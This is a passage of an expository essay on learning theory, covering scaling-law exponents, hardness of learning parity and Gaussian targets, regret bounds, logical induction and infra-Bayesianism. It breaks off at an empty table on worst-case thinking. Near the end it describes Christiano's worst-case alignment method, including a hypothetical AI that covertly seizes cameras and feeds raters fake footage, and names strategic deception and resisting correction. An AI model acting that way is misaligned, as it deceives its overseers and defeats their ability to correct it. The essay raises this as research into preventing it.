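The researchers tested the prediction on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for H_n, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models at each context length. These losses approach H_n from above as the training set grows. Several architectures gave consistent values of γ.

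They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text and fitted the exponent of the resulting learning curve. The ranges for measured exponents in the following table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α = γ/2β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
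| Measured α, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α, all training sets fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, where the exponent is 0.185, ten times as much text makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long and reduces the excess loss by about 35%. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much text on TinyStories and about 136 times on WikiText.

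The theory also makes a more detailed prediction about the loss at each context length n. Multiplying this loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of training data by n^(2β) should make the learning curves for different n fall on a single curve. The curves nearly coincided for GPT-2-style transformers on both datasets. An exception was a LLaMA-style transformer on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an α of 0.25, but the model's overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

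The predicted exponents for two different kinds of text are about right, and nobody adjusted a parameter to fit the learning curves. This is a considerable success, and it partly meets Ege Erdil's demand for concrete predictions. But the prediction can't be made before training, because measuring γ requires at least one well-trained model. It also covers only the slope of the learning curve, so two models could follow the same law and have very different losses.

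The agreement on TinyStories weakens as the fit includes larger training sets. The measured range drifts downwards and, with all twelve sizes included, barely overlaps the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the law to break down when the usable context approaches the longest context the model can take. On WikiText, they had to fit β only at distances up to 32 tokens, because the correlations follow a different power law beyond that.

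They also acknowledge that their experiments reach usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. It is unknown whether the law holds for models with trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. On some artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks improve faster than γ/2β predicts because they apply what they learn at one position to all the others, so γ/2β is not a limit for every learner.

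### Power laws without power-law data

The derivation turns power laws in text into a power law in the loss, and several earlier theories also trace scaling laws to power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that data without power laws can produce the same kind of curve. They built a random graph with 8,192 nodes and an average of about 13 neighbours per node, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour. The walk visits the nodes with similar frequencies, and correlations along it decay exponentially.

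Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still had learning curves close to a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75. A power law fitted the curves with a mean squared error about 24 times smaller than an exponential's. This is partly to be expected, because the next node depends only on the current one, so the task amounts to learning a table of probabilities. If a learner estimated the table by counting, its excess loss would also follow a power law, falling as 1/P, because the variance of an average falls as 1/P.

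The result does not refute the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. In a random walk, only the last node helps with prediction, so a longer usable context doesn't help. All the improvement comes from learning to use context that was available from the start, which is the case where δ sets the exponent. But the result shows that a power law in the loss is not evidence of a power law in the data. Support for the theory has to come from the particular exponents it predicts and from the match between the separate curves.

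Barkeshli and colleagues also varied the complexity of the data. They trained two-layer transformers on text sampled from a bigram model (in which each token depends only on the one before it), text generated by small transformers, and ordinary web text. The table gives the average exponents they found.

| Training data | Exponent for more data | Exponent for more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a graph | 0.75 | 1.03 |
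| Text from a bigram model | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

As the data become more like natural language, the exponent for parameters falls by about half, while the exponent for data changes much less between the bigram model and web text. Structure in the data therefore affects the exponents but not the power-law form.

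The data exponent of 0.41 for web text is more than twice the values that Cagnetta and colleagues measured. The datasets and models differ, but so does the method of fitting. Barkeshli and colleagues fit the loss as E + B·P^(−α), where the constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. They show that leaving out this constant can reduce the fitted exponent by a factor of two or more. Cagnetta and colleagues fit a straight line to the loss on logarithmic axes, and they rescale the losses at each context length without subtracting H_∞. If H_∞ is not negligible, both γ and the measured α will be too low. The two errors may partly cancel, but the agreement would then be between slopes over the tested range rather than between the exponents in the formula. A positive H_∞ would also help explain why the measured exponent on TinyStories falls as the fit includes larger training sets.

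Barkeshli and colleagues also found that their fitted exponents depended noticeably on which range of sizes they included. When they reanalysed the training runs behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the size of the network. They add that a better optimization method might improve small and large models by different amounts, which would change the exponent. Researchers would therefore need to agree more precisely on how to measure an exponent before they could test a theory that predicts it to within 10%.

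### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see this kind of work as part of an emerging science they call "learning mechanics". They compare it to statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise describe the course of training through a few aggregate quantities, such as the average loss. The evidence for it so far includes simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, and empirical regularities such as scaling laws. Simon and colleagues count predicting scaling laws among its open problems.

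Simon and colleagues explicitly prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. Physicists were already calculating the average error of simple learners in the classical period, but the predictions now concern networks and datasets that people use in practice. Simon and colleagues also want the theory to start from first principles and eventually derive any interim assumptions about training from them. The scaling derivation does not yet meet that requirement, because its assumption of fast learning within the context has experimental support but no proof.

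One can object that learning mechanics is less ambitious than classical learning theory. Classical theorists wanted guarantees that hold for any data, with every assumption stated. Simon and colleagues expect their laws to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. A critic could add that using a formula to predict a third exponent from two measured ones does not explain why language has the first two.

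The objection is fair about coverage but not about precision. A valid upper bound remains true however far the actual error lies below it, so no experiment can refute it, even if it is vacuous. A predicted exponent of 0.185 can be wrong, and the dispute over how to fit learning curves matters because resolving it could show that the prediction is wrong. An average-case law is more useful for predicting how much another trillion tokens will improve a model, but it gives no assurance about inputs chosen to make the model fail. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, where handcrafted cases may matter most.

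## Which assumptions about data make learning tractable

Learning mechanics gives up guarantees to make predictions about realistic data. A more conservative change to classical theory would keep the guarantees but require them to hold only for "natural" data. This needs a definition of natural data precise enough to use in a proof. Regularities measured in photographs suggest candidates such as smoothness and low intrinsic dimension, but conditions like these on the inputs do not make neural networks learnable.

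The obstacle is computational hardness, which the VC dimension does not measure. A problem is computationally hard if the examples determine the answer but no feasible calculation finds it. This differs from statistical hardness, in which the examples contain too little information to determine the answer.

### Parity functions

A parity function depends on a hidden set of positions in a string of n bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ possible hidden sets. For n = 100, the finite-class bound shows that about 1,450 examples are enough to reach ε = δ = 0.05 under any distribution, so parity is an easy problem by the standards of classical theory.

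If the strings are uniformly random, even fewer examples are enough. The unknown sᵢ is 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. The string 1011 with label 1 then gives the equation s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each example gives one such equation, and 110 random examples determine all 100 unknowns with probability above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves the equations in about a million elementary steps.

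Gradient descent cannot use this shortcut, because it adjusts a network using averages over many examples. Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes such learners. The learner chooses a function g(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within some tolerance τ of the average of g over the data distribution. The gradient of a network's error is such an average.

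Such a learner fails on parity because the answer to a query may rule out only a few candidates for the hidden set. If the labels were coin flips unrelated to the inputs, the average of g would be some number v. With parity labels, the average differs from v only to the extent that g correlates with the parity function that produced them. Any two parity functions are uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so g can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parity functions. For all the others, v is an acceptable answer to the query.

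With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, which is roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, each query eliminates at most a million of about 10³⁰ candidates, so the learner needs around 10²⁴ queries.

This argument allows each answer to contain the least helpful error within the tolerance, whereas sampling error in real training is random. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions* (2024) nevertheless calls the model a useful guideline to how hard learning is. Exceptions include special networks that Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed in 2020, on which gradient descent can imitate other algorithms, including Gaussian elimination. Researchers strongly believe, but have not proved, that ordinary networks cannot learn parity efficiently.

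Gaussian elimination also fails easily when some labels are wrong, because each wrong label gives a wrong equation. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) reports a widely held conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn parity under uniform inputs once some labels are wrong. Even with wrong labels, the number of examples needed remains modest.

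The difficulty in this problem comes from the labels rather than from adversarial inputs. When the inputs are uniform, no simple average reveals which bits determine the label. Medvedev and colleagues point out that the same labeling rule becomes easy to learn with different inputs. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, parity is the product of the hidden bits. Suppose there are ten hidden bits, and the training data contain independent bits that average 0.9 instead of 0. For a hidden bit, the average of bit times label is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, because the bit's square is 1, which leaves the product of the other nine. For any other bit, the average is 0.9¹¹, or 0.31. Ten thousand examples estimate each average to within about 0.01, which is enough to identify the hidden bits. The resulting rule is also correct on uniform inputs.

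### Gaussian inputs

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that learning can remain hard when the inputs come from a smooth distribution instead of being random bits. In its simplest example, the inputs x come from a standard Gaussian distribution and the target is cos(2π w\*·x), where w\* is a hidden vector. The learner tries to find w\* by adjusting w in cos(2π w·x) to reduce the squared error.

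The error surface's only local minima are w\* and −w\*, which give the same function, but the surface is almost flat except near these points. Far from both, the average squared error is 1. It is lower by only about 3 parts in a billion at a distance of 1 from w\*, and by less than 1% at a distance of 0.5. In high dimensions, a random starting point almost certainly lies in the flat region, where rounding and sampling errors are much larger than the gradient.

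Shamir proves that a more flexible learner would not help. He replaces the cosine with any well-behaved periodic function and the learner's formula with any network. At any fixed setting of the network's parameters, the gradient barely depends on the direction of w\*, with variation exponentially small in the smaller of the dimension and the squared length of w\*. A small two-layer network can compute or closely approximate such a target on any bounded region.

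He also proves a converse result, which limits what assumptions about the target can achieve. It applies to learners whose predictions do not depend on the choice of linear coordinates, such as gradient descent on inputs first rescaled to have a standard covariance. If a conjecture about random logical formulas holds, then for almost any target in a certain class of small networks, each such learner has some input distribution under which it cannot feasibly learn that target. This is because a linear change of the inputs turns any target in the class into any other, so a learner that could handle one target under all distributions could handle them all.

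Shamir concludes that an explanation of deep learning needs assumptions about inputs and targets together, so assuming only that the inputs are natural is too weak. The random hierarchy model makes a joint assumption, since its labels correlate with groups of symbols. *Multi-step learning and underlying structure in statistical models* (2016) studies a stronger one, that the input distribution fully determines the function to learn, through a rule known in advance.

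Later results show that hardness extends beyond periodic targets. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) summarises proofs from 2020 that learning general networks with one hidden layer under Gaussian inputs takes exponentially many queries. These proofs cover learners that query only the average of the label times a function of the input. In 2022, Sitan Chen and co-authors proved that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn with any statistical queries and, under cryptographic assumptions, with any efficient algorithm. Efficient algorithms do exist for networks whose weights satisfy extra conditions, for example on their rank or sign.

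### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

Gaussian inputs fill all available dimensions, unlike photographs. Kiani and colleagues therefore ask whether networks are learnable under the manifold hypothesis. They consider data spread without extreme concentrations over smooth surfaces (manifolds) of fixed intrinsic dimension d inside an n-dimensional cube.

One such assumption is a lower bound on a manifold's reach, which limits how sharply the manifold can bend. The reach is the largest distance D such that every point in the surrounding space closer than D to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on it. A curve that almost touches itself has a small reach even if it bends gently.

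This restriction is not enough to make learning tractable. Kiani and colleagues construct a one-dimensional curve from a Gray code, a list of bit strings such as 000, 001, 011, 010, where each string differs from the next in a single position. The curve passes near the corners of a high-dimensional cube in the order the list gives. A random point on the curve has enough coordinates that look like random bits for the proof for parity to carry over. Any statistical query learner therefore needs exponentially many queries to learn networks with one hidden layer, as long as the required reach grows more slowly than √n. The curve has no sharp bends, but its length is exponential in n.

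If the reach grows faster than √n, the manifold's volume (length, for a curve) can grow only as a power of n, and learning becomes feasible. Because the volume is limited, a manageable number of examples is enough for almost every point of the manifold to be close to one of them. A network of fixed depth with moderate weights cannot change its output abruptly, so a learner can copy the label of the nearest example instead of training a network.

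"Feasible" here means that the resources required grow as a power of n when d is fixed. The number of examples needed is roughly the volume divided by εᵈ, where ε is the required spacing. The curse of dimensionality therefore remains, but it depends on the intrinsic dimension d rather than the number of pixels. The theorem excludes the exponentially long curve but does not explain how networks learn from a million photographs.

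Kiani and colleagues trained networks on inputs from a ten-dimensional sphere, with targets from a class that is hard to learn from Gaussian inputs. With a thousand examples, the networks reached low test error regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. On inputs from the long curve, networks learned parity functions only when n was small, even though they received fresh examples at every step.

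It is unclear which regime real images belong to. Kiani and colleagues used a generative model to sample densely around individual images, and estimated an intrinsic dimension of 66 for handwritten 1s and 120 for handwritten 2s. For pictures of clothing, their estimates ranged from 125 to 596 depending on the type of garment. Pope and colleagues had earlier estimated between 7 and 13 for the whole MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Kiani and colleagues suggest that real data belong to an intermediate regime with varying dimension, which neither their hardness theorem nor their learnability theorem covers.

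### Between every distribution and one distribution

Theorists have proposed several ways to relax the demand that one guarantee cover all distributions equally.

In 1991, Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai worked out which classes of functions can be learned when the learner knows the input distribution D. They measured the distance between two functions as the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from D. A class is learnable under D if and only if, for every ε > 0, there is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list. The learner can then choose a function from the list, and the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

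This condition is much weaker than finite VC dimension. For example, any distribution D over finite texts places all but ε of its probability on some finite number K of texts. There are only 2^K ways to label these, so every class of yes-or-no rules about texts is learnable under D. But the bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to K, which could be extremely large, and nobody knows the distribution of English text. The condition also places no limit on computation, so parity under uniform inputs counts as learnable with about n examples.

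In 2021, Olivier Bousquet and co-authors fixed the data distribution D first and then asked how quickly the error falls as the sample grows. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the target labels every number from some threshold t upwards "yes". A learner can answer "yes" for every number from the smallest "yes" example it has seen upwards. Let p be the probability of the smallest "yes" number that D can produce. Once the learner has seen that number, it makes no more mistakes. The chance of missing it in m examples is (1 − p)^m, so the expected error falls exponentially when D is fixed. A distribution-free analysis allows an adversary to choose a new p for each m. By choosing p = 1/m, the adversary can keep the expected error at about 0.37/m, which falls much more slowly.

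Bousquet and co-authors proved that, when some function in the class fits the target, every nontrivial class has one of three best possible rates: exponential, proportional to 1/m, or arbitrarily slow. Some classes with infinite VC dimension have exponential rates. However, the constants depend on D, as p does in the example. Since p is unknown, the learner cannot determine how many examples will be enough.

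Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced **smoothed analysis** to explain why the simplex method for optimization is fast in practice although contrived inputs make it slow. They let an adversary choose the input but then added a little random noise, which removes worst cases that depend on exact coincidences. Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, study a version for learning in which the labels need not follow any rule in the class being learned. The learner's error must be close to the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves when slight Gaussian noise is added to the inputs, which is a more lenient standard than the lowest error on the original inputs.

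A halfspace classifies points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. The known method for halfspaces takes time d^k, where d is the number of dimensions and k grows roughly as 1/σ² for noise of size σ, so halving the noise roughly quadruples the exponent. Diakonikolas and Kane proved the first lower bounds for this problem in the statistical query model. Smoothing the inputs would not remove Shamir's examples either, because their Gaussian inputs are already smooth.

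Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed in 2023 that a learner that relies on an assumption about the data, for instance that the inputs are Gaussian, should come with a test that accepts or rejects the data. If the test accepts, the learner's output must be nearly as accurate as the best hypothesis in the class, whatever the true distribution. The test must also usually accept data that satisfy the assumption, so it can't simply reject everything.

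No finite sample can establish that a distribution is close to Gaussian in the usual strong senses. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's test for halfspaces instead checks certain averages of products of coordinates, which are the only facts about the Gaussian that their proof needs. Testing adds little to the running time for halfspaces, but they proved that for convex sets any learner with a test must be dramatically slower than one that assumes the data are Gaussian. A user whose data fail the test gets no guarantee. The method can't yet be applied to photographs because nobody has a list of checkable properties under which networks provably learn.

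**A chosen training distribution.** Medvedev and colleagues let the training inputs differ from the test inputs, as in the parity example with biased bits. If the training distribution may depend on the target function, it can encode a description of the target, and a specially built network can then learn anything that a small circuit computes. They call this a form of "cheating". In a stricter version, the training distribution may depend on the test distribution and the class but not on the target, and parity with noisy labels is still learnable. This approach requires finding a helpful distribution and obtaining correct labels for inputs drawn from it. Medvedev and colleagues argue that much of modern machine learning works this way, by improving the training data and leaving the algorithm alone. If so, a theory of natural data would explain only part of why training succeeds.

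### Learned features under every distribution

Some theorists suspected that distribution-free analysis could not capture the main advantage of neural networks, which is that they learn their own features. A simpler method fixes a list of features in advance and learns only how to weight them. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, proved that if gradient descent can learn a class under every input distribution, then a weighted sum of random features can approximate most functions in the class. The number of features needed is at most polynomial in the resources used for training. Karchmer and Malach interpret this result as a limitation of distribution-free learning, since random features are known to be weak.

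Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed the general question as an open problem in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* They measured the power of fixed features by dimension complexity, the smallest number of features for which every function in the class is the sign of a weighted sum of them. For parity on n bits, this number is exponential in n.

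In *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026), Patel answered part of the question by finding a class that a statistical query algorithm can learn under every distribution far more efficiently than the class's dimension complexity would suggest. His algorithm was not a neural network, but in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (October 2026), Barzilai proved that a two-layer network can learn the same class.

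Each input in this class consists of m blocks of m² bits (for m = 10, ten blocks of 100 bits). Each block has its own rule, which requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0. The label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule.

Barzilai trains the network in two stages. The first updates the hidden layer once, using a gradient computed with random noise added to the neurons' thresholds. The noise leaves some neurons responding to only a few positive examples. After the update, each of these neurons counts how many bit values in an input never occurred in its examples. If those examples all satisfied a block's rule, the counted values include every possible violation of the rule. The second stage adjusts only the output weights, which combine the counts into an approximation of all the rules. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

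For a permitted error ε, training requires total resources of at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))) for any input distribution. Any fixed list of features must contain at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0. For large m, this number exceeds any fixed power of the bound on training resources.

This is consistent with Karchmer and Malach's theorem, which concerns approximating most functions in a class, whereas dimension complexity requires the features to represent every function exactly. The advantage that Barzilai proves might therefore shrink or vanish if the features only had to approximate most functions.

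The result also has little direct bearing on practice. The network's layout matches the blocks of the problem, and Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent without added noise would work. If we set all the unspecified constants to 1 and ε to 0.1, the amount of training required falls below the number of fixed features only when m exceeds about 300 million. But the proof shows that requiring success under every distribution does not always erase the difference between learned and fixed features. This removes one reason to think that distribution-free theory could never describe what is distinctive about deep learning.

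### A defence of learning theory

Learning theory was never only distribution-free. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced the VC entropy in 1971, Blumer and colleagues defined learnability under a particular distribution in 1989, and Benedek and Itai characterised it two years later. This history refutes the critics' claim that theorists overlooked the role of the distribution.

When theorists proved concrete results for particular distributions, they usually chose uniform bits or Gaussian vectors, which are convenient for proofs and look like noise. Learning general networks under those distributions turned out to be computationally hard, so dropping the worst case over distributions did not lead theorists to predict that networks would succeed. They would also have needed a suitable assumption about how labels depend on inputs.

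Some theorists said publicly that the theory needed to change. Under a 2015 call, the European Research Council gave about €1.34 million to a project at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The project's summary, CORDIS's *Practically Relevant Theory of Deep Learning*, says that "we do not understand why deep learning is at all possible" and proposes "a departure from worst-case analyses" in favour of a more optimistic theory that depends on the data. In 2016, Shamir criticised hardness proofs that rely on artificial distributions. In 2025, Karchmer and Malach still named the goal of distribution-free learning as a possible source of theoretical pessimism.

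These statements are good evidence that specialists found worst-case results unhelpful for explaining practice. But the pessimism they describe is mostly about computation. The theorems implied that training should take too long, not that a trained network should fail on new data. The criticism based on the VC dimension is about generalization, and for parity the classical guarantees are too optimistic about practice rather than too pessimistic. About 1,450 examples are enough according to the finite-class bound, but ordinary gradient descent appears unable to find the answer in them.

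## Where agent foundations reasons about the worst case

Much of the early work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Typical problems are how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to check, and how it should plan in a world that contains agents as complex as itself. Like the classical learning theorists, researchers in this field want results that do not depend on the details of one environment, so many of their definitions include a worst case. The worst case may be the worst betting strategy, the worst probability distribution or the worst way that neural networks could turn out.

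### Guarantees measured by regret

The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out a learner that has low regret on all possible data. Regret is the learner's shortfall against the best member of a fixed comparison set, so it can be low even on data where the learner does badly, because every member of the set does badly there too.

The standard example is Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s. Suppose 1,000 forecasters make predictions for 10,000 rounds, and each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1. Hedge gives every forecaster an initial weight of 1. In each round it copies one forecaster, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight. It then multiplies the weight of every forecaster that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small number fixed in advance.

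We can bound the regret by following the total weight. If the best forecaster makes L errors, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL), so the total is at least that. But the total also shrinks whenever Hedge is likely to be wrong. A round in which Hedge errs with probability p multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). With N forecasters and T rounds, combining these two facts gives

expected errors of Hedge − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

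The right side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives √(T ln N / 2). For 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186 errors. The derivation assumes nothing about the data. An adversary may even choose each outcome after seeing the weights, as long as it does not see Hedge's random choice.

The guarantee holds even if the best forecaster is poor. If that forecaster makes 500 errors, Hedge makes at most about 686 on average. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, Hedge makes about 5,000, like any other method. The luckiest of 1,000 independent guessers would make about 4,840 errors, so Hedge's regret of about 160 is within the bound even though its predictions are no better than chance.

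### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to be at least as confident in B as in A whenever A implies B. Every provable statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one based on a stock market. The agent's probability for a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements, and the agent revises its prices. A trader is a program that sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. It exploits the agent if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit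 it, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time on day n grows at most as a power of n.

If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 forever, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. The prices must also reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could detect. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

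The worst case here is taken over traders, which test the agent's beliefs but do not produce the facts. The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is that, for any computable procedure that adds statements to the list, a computable sequence of prices can meet the criterion. The theorem does not require a probability distribution over mathematical facts or an assumption that the facts follow a pattern.

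However, the logical induction criterion doesn't limit how long an agent may take to reach good beliefs. A trader may make a very large profit as long as it is finite, and changing the prices on a finite number of days does not affect whether an agent is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and they have only poor bounds on how fast its beliefs improve. The algorithm also makes no decisions, including about which questions to think about.

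### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives more weight to those that predict well. Standard results assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. An introductory essay, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that no agent in the real world can rely on this assumption. The agent must leave some environments out because of the no-free-lunch theorems, and it cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it or is more complex than it is.

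The essay gives an example of how badly a Bayesian can then do. An agent believes it is watching flips of a coin with unknown bias, but the actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. Its estimate of the probability of heads swings between about 2/3 and 1/3 forever, and is always furthest off when a new run begins.

A commenter questioned whether complexity is the obstacle. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of nodes and returns either the size of the largest group whose members are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between members. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart by asking about one fully connected network of n nodes, for which the answers are n and 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could specify a learnable set of hypotheses that includes an exact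 description of the universe. This judgement seems right for agents in the physical world, though it is not a theorem.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to deal with this problem, as she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a credal set instead of a single probability distribution. A credal set is a closed set of distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges an action by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set.

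*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates credal sets with a ball drawn from an urn whose contents are unknown. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the ball is red, and an agent believes only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent will pay at most 30 for this ticket, and at most 30 for one that pays 100 if the ball is not red. A Bayesian who assigns red a probability of 0.5 would pay up to 50 for either.

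This caution can protect an agent from a better-informed opponent. In an example from the introductory essay, an agent called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which one to ask. A player can refuse to bet, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him that one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose. She refuses to bet because any bet has a negative expected value under some member of this set, while refusing has a value of zero under all of them.

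Ingrid's credal set is given in advance, but an agent usually has to learn which set applies. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and observes an outcome. Each hypothesis M assigns to every action a a credal set M(a). Nature may choose any distribution from the true hypothesis's set, and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. Over T rounds, the regret is

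T × (max over a of min over P in M(a) of the expected reward) − expected total reward.

The agent therefore competes with someone who knows the true credal sets but not which distributions nature will pick. Hedge competes with the best forecaster in hindsight, which is often a higher standard. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that in some sequential decision problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. That result doesn't apply to their weaker standard.

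One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for describing its own movements and the objects it handles, but the robot can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities. The theory still assumes that some hypothesis in the agent's class is true, but a hypothesis has to describe only part of the world.

Computation is another obstacle, as it is for neural networks. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an efficient algorithm for a special case in which linear equations define the average outcomes the adversary can choose. Their learner starts by guessing a small set of these outcomes. It plays one action for a block of rounds, averages the results to reduce noise, and enlarges the set only if the average falls outside it. It never has to learn about options the adversary doesn't use. A refined version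 has regret proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, but several slight generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so they very probably have no efficient algorithm. Other researchers have begun to build agents on infra-Bayesian principles, for example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

### Looking for a plausible failure

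Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, uses a less formal worst case. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize. Christiano looks for a training method that would work however those facts turn out. He proposes an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. If he succeeds, he changes the algorithm or looks for another.

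One such algorithm trains a model to predict what a set of cameras will record after each possible action, and people rate the predicted videos. In the failure story, the model understands the world better than the raters do, and a search for highly rated plans finds one that covertly takes control of the cameras and shows the raters convincing fake footage. Christiano does not know whether this would happen, but as far as he can tell, the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, which is enough for him to reject the algorithm.

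The requirement of plausibility excludes some stories. For a later proposal, Christiano imagined a model that predicts everything by simulating atoms. This story was inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the problem returned in a revised story about a model whose concepts are merely lower-level than human ones.

This method therefore considers the worst case among the possible facts about learning that researchers find plausible. Christiano argues that thinking of one failure is often quicker than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and that a solution found this way is more likely to work for future systems. If every algorithm seemed to fail, he would consider adding an assumption about the world. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%, and expected applied work to still take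 up most of the effort.

### A bet on structure

The alignment theorist John Wentworth takes the opposite approach. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most details of a physical system have no effect far away from it, and that a small summary captures the details that do. For a gas in a sealed container, the summary might be its temperature and pressure. Under the hypothesis, very different learners, including people and neural networks, will also tend to arrive at the same summaries. If so, an AI's internal concepts would often match human ones, and people could more easily find out what the AI represents.

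Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have worked on a precise version. They look for a variable whose value, once known, makes the parts of a system independent, and which an observer can determine from any one part. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. The first and second thousand flips are related only through the bias, and each half reveals the bias to within a few percentage points, so the bias approximately meets both conditions.

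Many distributions have no such variable. One example is a pair of bits that agree three-quarters of the time. A variable that can be determined exactly from either bit alone would have to be constant, and a constant cannot explain why the bits are correlated. The hypothesis is therefore an empirical claim that could be false. The dead leaves model of photographs is somewhat encouraging, because the shade of grey shared by all of a shape's patches can be read from any visible one.

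### Reasons for assuming the worst

People may assume the worst about AI for quite different reasons. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separated several of them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He pointed out that each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
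|---|---|
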